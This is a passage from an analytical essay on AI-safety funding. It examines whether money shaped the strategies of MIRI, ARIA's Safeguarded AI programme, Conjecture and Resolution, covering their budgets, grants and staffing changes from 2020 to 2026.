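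These gifts are the closest thing to an experiment in MIRI's accounts, because their size probably owed a lot to the boom in cryptocurrency prices, which had nothing to do with whether alignment theory was going well. Both donors had supported MIRI before, and MIRI described the new gifts as contributions to its research programme. If funding determined what MIRI did, its research should have grown after them.

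MIRI's spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.3 million in 2022, although its net assets tripled over the same period. Its leaders had lost confidence in their research, so they did not expand it even when they had the money.

The anonymous donor restricted only when MIRI could spend the gift. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. The donor thus spread the money over the years in which MIRI looked for a new plan, found one and hired people for it.

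### Could MIRI afford its theorists?

MIRI ended 2023 with $19.7 million. Even without the portion it could not spend until 2025, it had enough to keep spending at its 2023 rate for two more years. Scott Garrabrant's pay and benefits came to about $207,000 in 2023. Employing five researchers at that rate would have cost about $1 million a year, or 15% of MIRI's spending, so their departure was not due to MIRI running out of money.

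MIRI also rejected fiscal sponsorship for the theorists, but its announcement does not mention a donor who was ready to fund the arrangement. The decision is good evidence that MIRI's leaders did not want to run a theory group, and weaker evidence that they refused actual money.

Any reserve is limited, so a million dollars for theory is a million less for the campaign. A defender of the funding explanation could cite this tradeoff, but the leaders' decision would still depend on how they ranked the two plans.

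The same defender might point out that donations fell sharply before MIRI turned to campaigning. From 2022 to 2024 it received only $3.4 million in donations and spent $18.7 million. But it held no fundraiser in those years. If MIRI changed course to attract money, the change took a long time to work. Donations kept falling after it announced the new plan, and in 2024 they were slightly less than its investment income.

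Personal gain doesn't explain the turn well either. Eliezer Yudkowsky's pay rose from $188,000 in 2022 to $573,000 in 2023, for reasons not stated in the accounts. But most of MIRI's money at that time came from reserves it had built up before its campaign, and in 2021, also before the campaign, it paid another employee about $600,000.

MIRI's savings therefore meant its leaders could drop one plan and build up another without anyone outside having to agree. The drawback is that an institute that relies on each year's donations has to persuade its donors before it changes course, and MIRI had less of this chance for donors to spot a mistake.

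### Who paid for the campaign

By late 2024, MIRI had shelved a planned fundraiser because it still had $16 million, enough for just over two years. It had spent less than expected, and its investments had done well. It thought the new strategy might be easier to fund because the argument for it was simpler. But it said it would have to change its plans drastically if the money didn't come.

A year later MIRI asked for $6 million. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million, and it usually aims to hold two years' spending, which was by then $16 million. The appeal raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of that. The $3.4 million total was 57% of what MIRI had asked for, but the appeal was still its most successful fundraiser.

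Most of the donors were new, but 62% of the money came from people who had given before, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Some of these returning donors may have been backing the judgement of MIRI's leaders more than any particular plan. If so, an institute that changes its plan loses fewer donors than expected, and its donors put less pressure on it to choose one plan over another.

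Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million. These gifts, with the fundraiser, roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz co-founded Good Ventures, which had paid most of the 2020 grant, so the same fortune helped fund MIRI's research and then its campaign. His gift came almost three years after Yudkowsky's call in TIME for a worldwide ban, much too late to have caused the turn, though it may determine how long the campaign lasts.

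### One public programme and its director

Guaranteed safe AI had more funding than MIRI's theory did. ARIA budgeted £59 million (roughly $75 million) for it, while MIRI spent $53 million in total from 2010 to 2024.

Here too the belief came before the money. David Dalrymple had published his plan more than a year before ARIA launched the programme that gave him the means to pursue it.

The money then brought in newcomers, many of whom seem to have already had a suitable speciality. One of the 22 theory projects that ARIA funded is about Petri nets, a way of diagramming processes, and another uses ideas from statistical physics and computing to build models at several scales. These researchers may care a great deal about AI risk, but accepting a grant for mathematics they already do well is not evidence that they changed their minds about how to survive superintelligence. Seven of the 22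 projects had closed by the time of ARIA's later list.

ARIA also set aside £14.2 million for three to six teams to build software tools and interfaces, according to its *Safeguarded AI TA1.2 and TA1.3 programme solicitation* (2025). The projects were to last more than two years, with a decision after the first 12 months on whether each should continue. Outsiders can easily see a programme with that many teams, calls and deadlines, so when it changes direction, a decision by its director and a few managers can look like a change of opinion across the whole field.

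### Did ARIA pay for a rival design?

Conjecture, the company Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour co-founded, has its own proposal for safer AI, called cognitive emulation. The idea is to build systems that reason in humanlike steps and have humanlike limits, so that people can follow what they do and predict what they can't do.

ARIA probably gave Conjecture a small grant. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026) reports that an automated check found an ARIA entry called "Cognitive Emulation: Our Path to Safeguarded AI", with Conjecture's name beside it and marked "closed". The wiki rated this match at only 50% because its record did not identify the recipient. The entry belongs to the machine-learning part of the programme, in which ARIA paid at most five teams to write full proposals. If they shared the £1 million for that phase equally, each received at least £200,000. ARIA cancelled the main award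 before any team could win it, so it seems to have paid Conjecture to describe its design but not to build it.

If Conjecture did receive the grant, the money had no visible effect on its founders' ranking. Leahy and Alfour argued for a halt in 2024 and still did in 2026, though by then they no longer had an award to lose.

### Theory finds new money

After the theorists left MIRI, other donors were slow to support them. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski wrote that he had not yet secured funding. The new Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received relatively little money. A person involved in the effort expected most of the researchers to keep applying for funding separately.

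Public money supported some neighbouring work. ARIA paid for Vanessa Kosoy's learning theory, and in July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research in many countries. The institute later announced the first 60 awards and put total support at £27 million. That money is for alignment research in general, of which agent foundations is a small part.

The large sums came in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK institute, and colleagues founded Resolution, a nonprofit, to work on alignment through theory and experiments. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported in July that Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, had promised it $160 million. That is about three times what MIRI spent in 15 years. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million as the base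 and the other $52 million as conditional on hiring and on how much computing it needs.

Resolution has since set up an agent foundations team. Its five members include Garrabrant, Demski and Jeremy Gillen, whom Soares had once advised. They plan to continue in the spirit of MIRI's old team, with projects on concepts, trust between minds and the foundations of game theory.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy consulted eight academics and spent many weeks of work before it gave MIRI half a million dollars. In 2026 the same organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm a grant 320 times as large. Agent foundations is only one of several areas at Resolution, so the grant doesn't mean that the funder now believes in it. The funder has also deliberately changed its process, and *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) explains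 that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

Resolution gave two reasons for being ambitious now, one based on evidence about the plan and the other on funding. AI systems had become good enough to make real theoretical progress, and much more money was becoming available for AI safety. Resolution had also written that every one of its research bets could fail, and that it was not confident automated research would work in time.

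Coefficient Giving's spending makes the timing test harder to interpret. It committed $168 million to AI safety, security and related training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. One of its main reasons for the increase was that powerful AI now seemed likely to arrive sooner. Funders and researchers read the same news, so if grants shift a month before researchers change their plans, both may be responding to the same forecast. Some of them also know each other's arguments firsthand. Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI when it turned to mathematics, now works at Coefficient Giving.

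### Little money for smarter humans

Yudkowsky and Soares call human enhancement the most promising use of a halt, but no grant for such work comes close to the sums above. Coefficient Giving's account of its expansion covers AI safety, biosecurity, global health and farm animal welfare, but doesn't mention making people smarter.

The plan has some backers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has run a grant round in this area, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has looked for supporters on Manifund. Large funders also have an ordinary reason to hold back, because a donor who expects powerful AI within a few years gets little from research that will first benefit people not yet born. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans specifically for such short timelines.

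Donors who hope for a halt have less reason to withhold money, and a few million dollars could make a large difference in a field with so little funding. MIRI can leave the biology to others, but that doesn't explain why so few donors who agree with MIRI have funded it.

The shortage of funding counts against the idea that money creates pessimists' beliefs. Enhancement rose in Yudkowsky's ranking without a wealthy sponsor, and he and Soares kept recommending it when they had almost nothing to gain from it.

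### Three things money can change

Money might change what people believe, which beliefs have staff, or which plans outsiders notice.

The evidence that money changed beliefs is weak. MIRI's leaders dropped research when they had plenty of money, Dalrymple had his plan before he had a budget, and Demski kept his plan through a period without a salary. A slower effect is harder to rule out. Students tend to enter fields that have jobs, learn to see the problem as their supervisors do, and become the next generation of experts. Over ten years, grants could therefore change what most people in a field believe, even if nobody changed their mind for money.

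Money had a much clearer effect on staffing, because people can rarely work full-time on a plan without funding, even if they believe in it. It let MIRI triple its spending on its chosen programme, gave Dalrymple 22 teams of theorists, and left agent foundations without a proper institutional home for about two years.

Outsiders then judge by the work they can see. Suppose ten pessimists favor theory, ten favor a halt and ten favor enhancement. A new donor hires eight of those who favor theory, while other donors can afford only two people for each of the other plans. Anyone who counts jobs will conclude that two-thirds of pessimists prefer theory, when only one-third do. If the new donor leaves, they will report that support for theory has collapsed, even though the same ten people still favor it.

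People who hold theory jobs may prefer another plan. Gillen wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team's research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that he generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it. A count of staff in late 2026 would still include him as a supporter of theory.
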